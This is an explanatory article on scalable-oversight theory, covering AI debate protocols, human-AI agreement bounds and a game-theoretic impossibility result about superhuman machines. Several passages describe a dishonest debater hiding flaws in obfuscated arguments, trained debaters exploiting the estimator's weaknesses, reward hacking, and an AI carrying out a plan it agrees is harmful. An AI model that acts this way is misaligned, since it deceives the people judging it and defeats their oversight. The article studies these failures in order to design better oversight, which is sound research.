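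Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones to the judge, because they may also be long and fail if any one step fails. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. They thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. Such an argument is either small enough to search or robust enough that only many flaws could make it fail. Later protocols have used both approaches.

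### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one AI system, Alice, writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. A second system, Bob, checks the steps and points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. Alice cannot hide a flaw, because Bob can check every step himself. Both debaters need only polynomial time, and the honest one wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

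An oracle represents human judgement. When a debater consults it, the query stands for an AI system predicting what a person would say, but when the judge consults it, a real person has to answer. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the number of answers needed from real people in each debate would not grow with the length of the argument.

Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a case where human answers are random. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw in its method. Alice excludes one study and states that a rater would find such a flaw with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

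Small errors at each step could still add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if no rater's probabilities shift by more than δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times δ, for some fixed number K. The number of ratings the judge needs then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, Alice's estimate has to be right to within 1/600, and the judge collects about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Researchers seldom try to keep the constants small in proofs of this kind, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different constants.

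A more basic limit is that Alice has to write everything down. For a large software change, she would need to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer in a few steps of its own, while a version of the reasoning that a person could judge is far too long to produce. A debate that explores only part of this long version has to split claims into sub-claims again, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

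### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to defeat obfuscation while still splitting claims into parts. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each combination of answers is, without having to find the false sub-claim. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that one until it reaches something a person can judge. If she named the direction of Bob's error correctly, her reward is proportional to its size. She is also rewarded if his probabilities for the sub-claims are inconsistent with the one he gave earlier for the whole claim.

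Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being it. The sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate herself.

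The proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. He needs more computing power than she does, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. With ten sub-claims, that term alone is about a billion, so each step must have only a few sub-claims.

This protection can also make an honest debater lose. Bob can defeat a correct argument by doubting every part of it slightly, so Alice needs arguments that survive such doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ·ε. An argument that needs all of 100 sub-claims to be true has ρ = 100. If exactly one sub-claim is false and each is equally likely to be false, then each has only a 1% chance of error, but the conclusion is certainly false.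 If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right, because the protocol cannot distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one.

The definition of stability in the 2025 preprint caused an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026. The original definition used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others. The corrected one uses marginal probabilities, which take each sub-claim by itself. The two probabilities can differ greatly. If exactly one of 100 sub-claims is false, the last has a 1% chance of being false, but this rises to 100% once the other 99 are known to be true.

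According to the corrected theorem, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she commits to her policy first. She has to commit first because the proof constructs Bob's policy from hers. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, guaranteeing that Alice is right on 95% of questions requires her to have a stable argument, and to know the answer to every sub-claim in it, on all but about one question in 25,600. The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so a judge can't use it to determine whether a particular answer is right.

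### Sampling the evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. It covers the same stable arguments, but its guarantee holds for each question separately. Suppose a social-science paper relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept it if most of 99 published papers are correct and support the assumption. Alice says that 66 do.

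Bob doesn't need to read all 66 papers. If the assumption is unsupported, at most 49 of them really back it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17 in 66, or slightly more than 1 in 4.

If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that such an argument is too sensitive. If he does, Alice loses at once.

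Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other sub-claims get zero, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4. Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. This is the same condition as the corrected version of stability.

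The whole protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, divides it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. These must add up to her answer by a rule that both sides accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates ρ. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights, and Alice has to divide that one in turn.
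4. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, the error carries over from each level to the next with probability at least 1/ρ, so she loses a debate of d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64. At that rate, running 64 debates exposes a wrong answer with probability about 63%, and running 293 raises this to 99%. An exhaustive search would have to examine 99³, or 970,299, sub-claims.

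| What Alice says about the 99 papers | Papers she must be wrong about if her conclusion is false | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | at least 17 of 66 | about 4 | about 64 |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | at least 1 of 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 support it, and all are needed | at least 1 of 99 | 99 | 970,299 |

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game. If Alice's answer is right and she has a low-ρ argument whose sub-claims she can solve, telling the truth wins whatever Bob does. If her answer is wrong, Bob can follow the sampling rule and, over enough debates, expose it with overwhelming probability whatever she does. He doesn't need to know which papers are wrong, whereas in the original game he had to find the false half himself. Li and colleagues expect that training can reach a dominant strategy more reliably than a Stackelberg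 equilibrium.

They also prove that no protocol that can only query human judgement can do essentially better on the same argument. However a checker chooses m queries, there is a set of final sub-claims whose errors would reverse the conclusion, but the checker has a probability of at most m/ρ^d of looking at any of them. An argument with those errors looks the same as a correct one unless the checker queries one of them. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker needs at least 52 queries to be right 90% of the time.

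This limit includes the human judgements that Bob predicts as well as those that people make. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with a single real judgement, but Bob would first have to examine all 970,299 final sub-claims.

Even robust arguments require a lot of resources when they are deep. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, ρ^d is more than a million. Mathematical proofs are poorly suited to debate at any depth because they usually fail if one step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate only for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

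### When the judge is wrong

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that debate needs a correct and unbiased human oracle. He adds that IP = PSPACE, a theorem behind this line of work, no longer holds once human judgement is involved. The theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Its proof requires access to the inner workings of the computation, and nobody has the code for human judgement. Nayebi accepts that doubly-efficient debate avoids this difficulty, but only by excluding every problem without an argument short enough to write out.

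Using two debaters is one way to avoid relying on the theorem. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single prover can also be enough in some cases. One such case is when the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers, a condition closely related to a low ρ. Another is when the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, though there is little reason to expect human judgement to do so.

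None of this helps if the person gives wrong answers. Suppose that in the 99-paper example the person misjudges 2% of final sub-claims at random and Alice must win all 293 debates. An honest Alice would have only a 0.3% chance of doing so. A more lenient rule could count her losses, since she would lose 2% of debates if she were honest and at least 3.5% if she were not. But telling these rates apart takes many more debates and requires knowing how often the person errs. The two rates also get closer as the argument gets deeper.

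Systematic errors are worse, because repetition doesn't average them out. Alice chooses the sub-claims, so she can build her case on statements that people wrongly believe. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the real oracle is likely to be flawed, and leave open whether debate can tolerate wrong answers to some questions. Irving notes that a safety-case sketch by the UK AI Security Institute and a research agenda by Anthropic identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

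### Experiments with people and language models

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used images instead of language. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was a classifier that received only the few pixels they revealed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

In 2023 and 2024, Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues ran experiments with language models that compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their mistakes in consultancy because the consultant obscured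 the relevant evidence.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about those comparisons. First, the clearest gains came from reading tests where the debaters could see a passage that the judge could not, so debate helped by showing the judge quotations. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller when Kenton and colleagues tested it on mathematics, coding and logic. Second, a consultant that has to defend an answer it would not choose may be an artificially weak baseline. The paper therefore also compares debate with a judge who sees only the answer, on tasks where the right answer can be verified.

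*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two expert models answer each question independently and keeps only the questions on which they disagree, so each model starts with its own answer instead of an assigned one. It then compares ordinary debate, where each model must defend its answer to the end, with a protocol in which the two work together to find the truth. None of the debate theorems covers the collaborative protocol, because they all rely on an opponent who gains by exposing an error.

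The choice of judge also affects the result. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges. The debates concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge to assess, and some model judges began with deliberately mistaken beliefs. Debate helped people correct their judgements. Its effects on the weaker language models ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy, and in most settings these models showed no comparable gain. This matters for training because human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues proposed that models trained to predict human verdicts should judge most debates, and the new results are a reason to test such models carefully.

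All these experiments test whether a debate helps its judge. The theorems also assume that training leads the debaters to the equilibrium. A debate-like method has already worked at scale in mathematics. Shao and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, trained models using one model that criticises a proof and another that criticises the criticism.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate. Both debaters started as copies of the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and argued about multiple-choice questions on passages of several thousand words. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, each with three debates per question. Every round updated the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and every fifth round also updated the prover by reinforcement learning.

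The debaters settled into policies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, rather than becoming honest. Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training by gradual adjustment can find, not to the small scale.

Their experiment can't rule that explanation out. The prover had at most 20 updates, and the estimator was no larger than the prover, although the theorem requires it to have much more computing power. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The experiment does show that a theorem about an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a particular training method will reach that equilibrium. Guan and Hou also worked from the 2025 version of the protocol, a month before the corrected proof appeared.

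## How many messages a person and an AI need to agree

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. A person and a single AI system could instead tell each other what they think until they agree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational agents with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree". If their estimates of some quantity are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if neither agent knows what evidence the other has.

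Aumann's theorem puts no limit on how long the agents must talk. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that agents who share a prior can get close to agreement in a fairly short conversation. Without a shared prior, the guarantees are much weaker. Nayebi (2026) concludes in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that aligning AI with all human values is intractable.

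### Four possible faults

Suppose a server has one of four equally likely faults, and restarting it fixes only faults 1 and 4. The assistant's logs show whether the fault is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. A warning light shows the person whether it is fault 4. Each knows what the other can observe, but not what the other has observed. They take turns stating the probability that a restart will work. The server in fact has fault 3.

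| | Faults the assistant thinks possible | Faults the person thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| **After the assistant states 1/2** | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| **After the person states 1/3** | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| **After the assistant states 0** | 3 | 3 |

The person learns nothing from the first message, because the assistant would have stated 1/2 for either pair. The person's reply rules out fault 4, since a person who had seen the warning light would have answered 1. The assistant now knows that the fault is number 3. When it changes its estimate to 0, the person can also conclude that the fault is number 3, because the assistant would have repeated 1/2 if the fault were 1 or 2.

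### The bound for a shared prior

Aaronson defines two agents as approximately agreeing if their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. He proves that agents who share a prior and take turns stating their estimates reach this point after at most 1/(δε²) messages. They need at most 64 messages to come within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, and at most 1,000 to come within 0.1 with probability 0.9. The bound does not depend on the number of possible states.

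The proof tracks the average square of an agent's estimate over all the states possible at the start. As an agent learns more, its estimates spread out towards 0 and 1 while their average stays the same, so the average square rises. In the server example, the assistant's first estimate is 1/2 whatever the fault, so the average square is 1/4. The person's reply is 1 for fault 4 and 1/3 for the others, which raises the average square to 1/3. The assistant's second estimate is 1/2 for faults 1 and 2, 0 for fault 3 and 1 for fault 4, which raises it to 3/8.

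Each message raises the average square of the estimates by the average squared difference between one estimate and the next. As long as the agents differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each increase is more than δε². The average square can never exceed 1, so the disagreement cannot last beyond 1/(δε²) messages.

Two bits per message are enough for the agents to agree. Aaronson imagines a listener who shares the prior and hears the whole conversation but has no other information. Each agent reports only whether its own estimate is well above, well below or close to the listener's. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), but the constant in the proof, which Aaronson did not try to make small, is 3,072, so 64 messages become almost 200,000.

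Agents like these behave very differently from people. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If both are ideal reasoners with a shared prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, because he will then have her estimate as well as his own evidence. The guarantee also depends on the prior being right, because the probability δ is the agents' own forecast of how often they will fail to agree. If the prior is wrong about the world, they may fail far more often.

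### Agents who start from different priors

Nayebi drops the shared prior and allows any number of agents and questions. He published the paper in February 2025 as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, and his latest version replaces the title and some of the bounds. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective f that scores every state between 0 and 1. The objectives could be helpfulness, honesty and privacy, for example, and the states could be the situations an AI system might meet.

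Each agent has its own prior and its own *partition*, which groups together the states that the agent can't tell apart. In the server example, the assistant's partition is {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The agents succeed if, for every task and every pair of agents, their expected values of f are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi treats assistance games and debate as special cases of this framework.

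For each task, the agents first exchange estimates until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's theorem. The first stage can be very long. Messages can split each of the N partitions at most D − 1 times, and if each agent can talk only to its neighbours in a ring, one split may take a number of messages proportional to N. The total for both stages is

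O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages

For one task and two agents, Nayebi's bound on the number of messages is O(D + 1/(ε²δ²)). If describing the task's state takes 40 bits, D is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, while the second term is 10,000 for ε = δ = 0.1. If the bound's unstated constant is 1 and the agents exchange one message per second, the conversation could last about 35,000 years. The second term could be smaller, since Aaronson's theorem for several agents has δ where Nayebi's bound has δ².

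The first term comes entirely from the different priors. In a 40-bit task, each agent could tell the other everything it has observed in at most 40 bits. If they share a prior, they then agree exactly. Even with different priors, they agree if their combined observations identify the state, because both can look up its score.

The hard case is two agents who have seen the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose neither has private information, and one thinks a plan has a 30% chance of being safe and the other thinks 70%. No message can rule out a state, so neither agent changes its estimate. Nayebi's proof relies on a lemma that disagreement always eventually leads to a message that surprises someone, and the lemma does not seem to cover this case.

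### How much communication is unavoidable

An upper bound shows that some method stays within a certain limit. Nayebi also proves lower bounds, to show that alignment itself takes a lot of communication. The table gives these lower bounds for one 40-bit task and two agents, with ε = 0.1 and constant factors of 1. The distance between the priors, ν, is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two priors give each state, and is also 0.1 in the second row.

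| Agents | Lower bound | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal agents using any protocol | MN² log(1/ε) bits | about 13 bits |
| Ideal agents who first build a common prior and whose messages shift beliefs gradually | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits | about 440 billion bits |
| Limited agents who learn by sampling, with priors that differ only in one very rare state | M·e^D samples | a number with about 480 billion digits |

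The bound for all protocols is small unless there are very many objectives. A million objectives would require about 13.3 million bits, which a computer can send in a moment. A person who answered one yes-or-no question per second would need about 154 days without a break. The task becomes hopeless if M is as large as D, meaning that every situation needs its own objective. Nayebi's claim about "all human values" is based on this case, but the theorem can't show whether human values are that fragmented. The factor N² comes from the number of pairs of agents. If each AI system has to agree with one person but not with the other systems, the number of pairs grows in proportion to N.

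The second bound applies when each bit changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. Nayebi considers this natural because agents usually revise their beliefs in small steps. But the condition excludes plain statements of fact, which people and AI systems make all the time. For example, an honest report that a warning light is on rules out every state in which the light is off, so it changes the relative likelihood of "on" and "off" states by an infinite factor.

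The third bound is more about finding rare states than about reaching agreement. Its limited agents can compute the score of any given state and sample from each other's priors. In the proof, the priors differ by only about e^−D, because of one extremely rare state, and the agents need about e^D samples to find it. But their expected scores before they see any evidence also differ by at most about e^−D, far less than any ordinary ε.

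Rare states still matter if one of them could be catastrophic. Nayebi concludes that *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high reward in ways its designers did not intend, is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and few samples. The bound shows only that sampling cannot rule out bad behaviour in every rare state. A system might still behave well in states that nobody checked.

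Nayebi's upper bound for limited agents with noisy messages grows exponentially with D and also with M²N⁷. In his example with one task, two agents, a common prior and a very loose tolerance of ε = δ = 1/2, the bound is about 10 to the power of 10^13.28 samples and evaluations, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

That figure is an upper bound for one method, so a better method might need far fewer steps. Most of those steps come from an extra requirement that the limited agents' messages be hard to distinguish from those of perfect reasoners. Aaronson introduced this requirement because two agents could otherwise agree without exchanging any messages, by ignoring their evidence and both answering 1/2. In his version, with two agents and a common prior, the computation grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶) but does not depend on the number of states.

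### Ideal agents facing the hardest tasks

In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi based his practical advice on the principle that people should avoid in practice anything that is inefficient even for cooperative, perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power. He argues that this ideal case is a useful benchmark precisely because real people and AI systems are not ideal reasoners. Noise, limited computation and dishonesty can make the same task harder.

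This inference may not hold for real tasks, which may be much easier than the worst cases behind the lower bounds. Each bound applies even to the best agents, but it shows only that agreement takes this much communication for some objectives and priors. Suppose a state takes 40 bits to describe but its score depends on only ten of them. Agents who know which ten can treat the task as having 1,024 states instead of about a trillion.

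Nayebi describes alignment as "tractable in principle" if people limit the number of objectives and carefully use the structure of each task. He suggests choosing a small set of objectives for each setting, such as writing code, or a small set that nearly everyone could accept. His own candidate is corrigibility, using the five ranked scores from his work on the off-switch game. When D is large, he recommends testing AI systems over several turns of interaction, mainly in the situations where failure would do the most harm.

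His results for limited agents also require the agents to have memory, a degree of rationality and some ability to model what the others think. The proof works if the noise in their messages makes small errors more likely than large ones, with the probability falling off gradually, but not if all errors up to some size are equally likely.

### Agreement without the right answer

Two agents can agree without having combined what they know. In a simpler version of the File Deletion Game, some code works only if it matches the computer's operating system. The person knows the system, the assistant knows the code, and all combinations are equally likely. Each gives the code a 50% chance of working, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. They therefore agree from the start, even though together they have enough information to be certain whether the code will work.

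*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies a condition, *rectangle substitutes*, that excludes such cases. Roughly, each side's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other side's, at every stage of the conversation. When the condition holds, agents who agree also have estimates close to the one they would make if they pooled everything they knew, and O(log(1/ε)) bits can be enough for them to get that close. The code example violates the condition because each piece of information is worthless alone, but the pieces together give the answer.

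*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who talk until they agree on the best action. They may exchange arbitrarily many bits before agreeing, even in games where a few bits would be enough to choose well. The payoff they get by agreeing can also fall exponentially as the number of bits needed to choose well increases. The rectangle substitutes condition holds only in games where the number of bits needed stays below a fixed limit, so it describes an especially easy kind of problem.

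Agreeing on an accurate estimate is not enough for alignment. An AI system can agree with a person that a plan is harmful and carry it out anyway, but the model excludes this possibility by assuming cooperative agents. The model also treats agreement the same regardless of who changes their mind, even if a person gives up their own view of what is good for them and adopts the assistant's.

Nayebi notes that agents don't always have to agree on full expected values. If f is 1 for the best action and 0 for all others, the framework covers agreement about what to do. He leaves open whether agreeing only on a particular measure of risk would take less communication.

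### Knowing what the other side could have observed

In the server example, the person understood the assistant's second message only because they knew what the assistant would have sent for the other faults. Aaronson and Nayebi both assume that all partitions are common knowledge. Aaronson points out that messages would otherwise be useless, since nobody would know how to update on them. He justifies the assumption by arguing that a complete description of the world includes what each agent knows, so an agent who can reason about the possible states can work out what the other would know in each of them.

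Aaronson himself raises the objection that the agents would seem to need larger brains than they have in order to consider every possible state of both their brains. He leaves the puzzle unresolved, but suggests that only a tiny part of what people know is relevant to any one conversation.

Nayebi's limited agents must be able to draw samples from one another's priors, though they don't need to know the partitions exactly. A person talking to a language model would therefore need to be able to imagine, with realistic probabilities, what the model might believe, and few users know enough about a model's training to do that.

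### Agreement through calibration

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presents protocols that require neither a common prior nor known partitions. In its example, a doctor and a prediction model assess one patient after another. The model was trained on far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, they take turns giving a probability until their probabilities are within ε of each other, and both later learn the outcome.

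The theorem requires *conversation calibration* instead of perfect rationality. For example, among all patients for whom the doctor said 30% and the model then answered 40% at the same point in the conversation, 40% must turn out to have the disease. The model's answers must match the disease rate in this way for every other pair of numbers, and the doctor's answers must meet the same condition.

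If both sides are calibrated, then over a long enough series of patients they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. This matches Aaronson's bound, and the argument is similar. A calibrated answer that differs from the previous one by more than ε lowers the average squared error, which cannot fall below zero. Longer conversations therefore end in more accurate predictions. In the code example, however, both sides would be calibrated at 50% and would learn nothing from each other.

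If the doctor and the AI each name only the treatment they think best, without stating probabilities, they agree within about 1/(εδ) rounds, however many outcomes are possible. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

Collina and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that makes any prediction model approximately calibrated, regardless of who the other party is. The person must also be approximately calibrated, but has no such help unless they follow an algorithm too. This requirement is weaker than perfect rationality, because an ideal reasoner with a correct prior always meets it.

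None of these limits on conversation length contains D. Agents without a common prior can therefore avoid the trillion messages if they repeatedly find out what happened, but they may need a great many cases. With five treatments, two possible outcomes, ε = δ = 0.1 and a constant of 1, the theorem for agreeing on treatments guarantees success with 90% probability only after about a billion patients, although far fewer may be enough in practice. The method suits diagnoses and forecasts, where people regularly learn the truth. It is much less useful for judging whether an AI system's long-term plan is safe, since people may see the outcome only once, when it is too late to change the plan.

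## A contest between a human and a superhuman machine

In most of the models so far, the AI player either shares the person's goal or argues in front of a person who judges. Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, has a person and a machine play directly against each other, each for its own payoff. Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, presents a theorem that four assumptions about this contest cannot all be true:

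- *Superhuman Machine*: the machine is a superhuman general AI.
- *Machine Strategy*: the person has access to the machine's strategy.
- *Rationality*: the person chooses a best response to that strategy.
- *Strategic Unpredictability*: the machine cannot predict the person's strategy.

Any three of these assumptions are consistent, but all four together are not. So if a rational and unpredictable person can read a machine's strategy, the machine is not superhuman in Ismail's sense.

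Rationality is the only assumption that has kept its name since Ismail's preprint *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022). There, Superhuman Machine was called "Superhuman AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Machine Strategy was called "Access", which lets the person read and copy the machine's source code but not change it. Strategic Unpredictability was called "Freedom of the Mind", meaning that nobody else controls or has access to the person's brain and that the machine may not clone it digitally.

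The preprint considers finite games in which two players take turns and see every earlier move. Because many games favour one side, the person and the machine play each game in both roles, as chess players take turns with the white pieces. One player *outperforms* the other if its expected total is higher, however often they repeat the pair of games. A machine is superhuman if it meets three conditions:

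1. It outperforms the person in at least one game.
2. The person never outperforms it in any game.
3. Experts never judge its strategy to be below the human average.

Machines have long beaten people at chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Ismail argues that a general AI should also excel at games in which both sides can gain or lose together, and his proof uses such a game.

### Ten chances to stop

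In the *centipede game*, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Ismail takes his payoffs from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998). In the ten-decision version, the first player makes the odd-numbered decisions. The table shows what each player receives if the game stops at a given decision.

| Game stops at decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Never |
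|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| **Second player** | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 11 |

At decision 10, the second player gets 12 by stopping and 11 by continuing, so they should stop. The first player can foresee this, so at decision 9 they should stop and get 10 rather than continue and get 9. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies at every earlier decision. The first player therefore stops at the first decision, and the two get 2 and 1 instead of the 12 and 11 they could have had.

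Aumann proves that play will end at the first decision if it is common knowledge at the start that both players choose rationally whenever they have to decide. If play could get past the first decision, there would be a last decision it could reach. The player deciding just before that one would know that the game would end at the next decision, and would do better to stop first.

Real players seldom behave this way. Experiments since 1992 have repeatedly found that the great majority of people continue at their first opportunity if the total grows during the game. Most people stop at once if the total stays the same.

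### Stopping one step ahead

Ismail's preprint first rules out a machine that uses backward induction. Such a machine stops immediately and earns far less than people usually do, so it fails the third condition. A machine that stops at the first decision with a probability above 0.75 also fails this condition. Its expected payoff is below 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5, and Ismail counts anything under 5 as below average in a game of this length.

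A superhuman machine must therefore be reasonably likely to continue. But a person who has read its strategy knows when it will stop, and can stop one step earlier. If the machine plans to stop at decision 7, the person stops at decision 6 and gets 8, while the machine gets 5. The next table gives the totals over two games, one in each role, when the person plays a best response.

| Machine's plan | Machine's total | Person's total |
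|---|---|---|
| Stop at its first decision | 3 | 3 |
| Stop at its third decision | 8 | 12 |
| Never stop | 20 | 24 |

The person outperforms every machine with a fixed plan to continue for a while in both roles. This violates the second condition, so Ismail concludes that no superhuman machine exists.

### A machine that leaves its last move to chance

This conclusion does not follow if the machine randomises, which the preprint allows. Suppose the machine continues until its last decision and then stops with probability 0.6. When the person moves second, they can stop at decision 8 and get 10, or continue and expect 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.2. When they move first, they can stop at decision 9 and get 10, or continue and again expect 10.2. A rational person continues both times and earns 20.4 in total, while the machine earns 21.2.

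The person could still finish ahead by stopping at decisions 8 and 9, which would give them 20 and the machine 16. But Ismail defines Rationality as maximising one's own payoff, and a person who does that will not give up 0.4 to reduce the machine's payoff by 5.2.

The proof does work against this machine if the person can also see the result of the random choice in advance, in which case the person earns 21.6 and the machine 17.6. Someone who can read a program may well be able to predict the choice, because most programs compute their "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value. This is impossible if the machine gets its randomness from a physical process. The example shows a gap in the preprint's proof, but it doesn't show that a superhuman machine is possible, since another game might still rule one out.

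### Winning is not the same as earning

A machine that never stops earns 20, and one that stops immediately earns 3. By Ismail's definition, the person outperforms the first machine but only ties with the second. Anyone who had a machine play for them would surely prefer the one that earns 20.

*Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (Ismail, 2022) proposes a standard that fits such games better. It judges an agreed plan by how much each player can be sure of if the other departs from the plan only when it gains by doing so. Suppose both players agree never to stop and neither randomises. The first player is then sure of at least 9 and the second of 11, compared with 2 and 1 under backward induction. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019) finds that this standard leads to cooperation in growing centipede games with four or more decisions. The standard favours the kind of machine that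 counts as beaten under Ismail's impossibility theorem.

The machine that stops at once is never outperformed, so only the third condition excludes it. That condition depends on who the experts are. In 2009, Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported that every chess grandmaster in their experiment stopped at the first chance. Levitt, List and Sadoff later found that none of their sixteen grandmasters did. A game theorist might also call stopping at once the correct solution and say that most people play the game badly.

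The second and third conditions conflict partly because the preprint's machine takes only the game as its input. A machine that could recognise its opponents could stop at once against someone who had read its code, forcing a tie, and cooperate with everyone else. It would then do well against ordinary players without letting the code reader outperform it.

### Reading a very large program

The person has to find a best response to a program that may be enormous. In the centipede game, they can do this simply by running a copy of the machine, continuing at every turn and seeing where it stops. This takes at most five decisions by the copy in each role, though a machine that randomises would require many runs. Each run may also need as much computing power as the machine, which Ismail suggests could be the most powerful supercomputer available.

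The contradiction requires only this one game, but Ismail assumes rationality in every game. Chess has far too many lines of play to test in this way, and owning a copy of a strong chess program does not enable a person to beat it. In games that never end, some programs have no computable best response.

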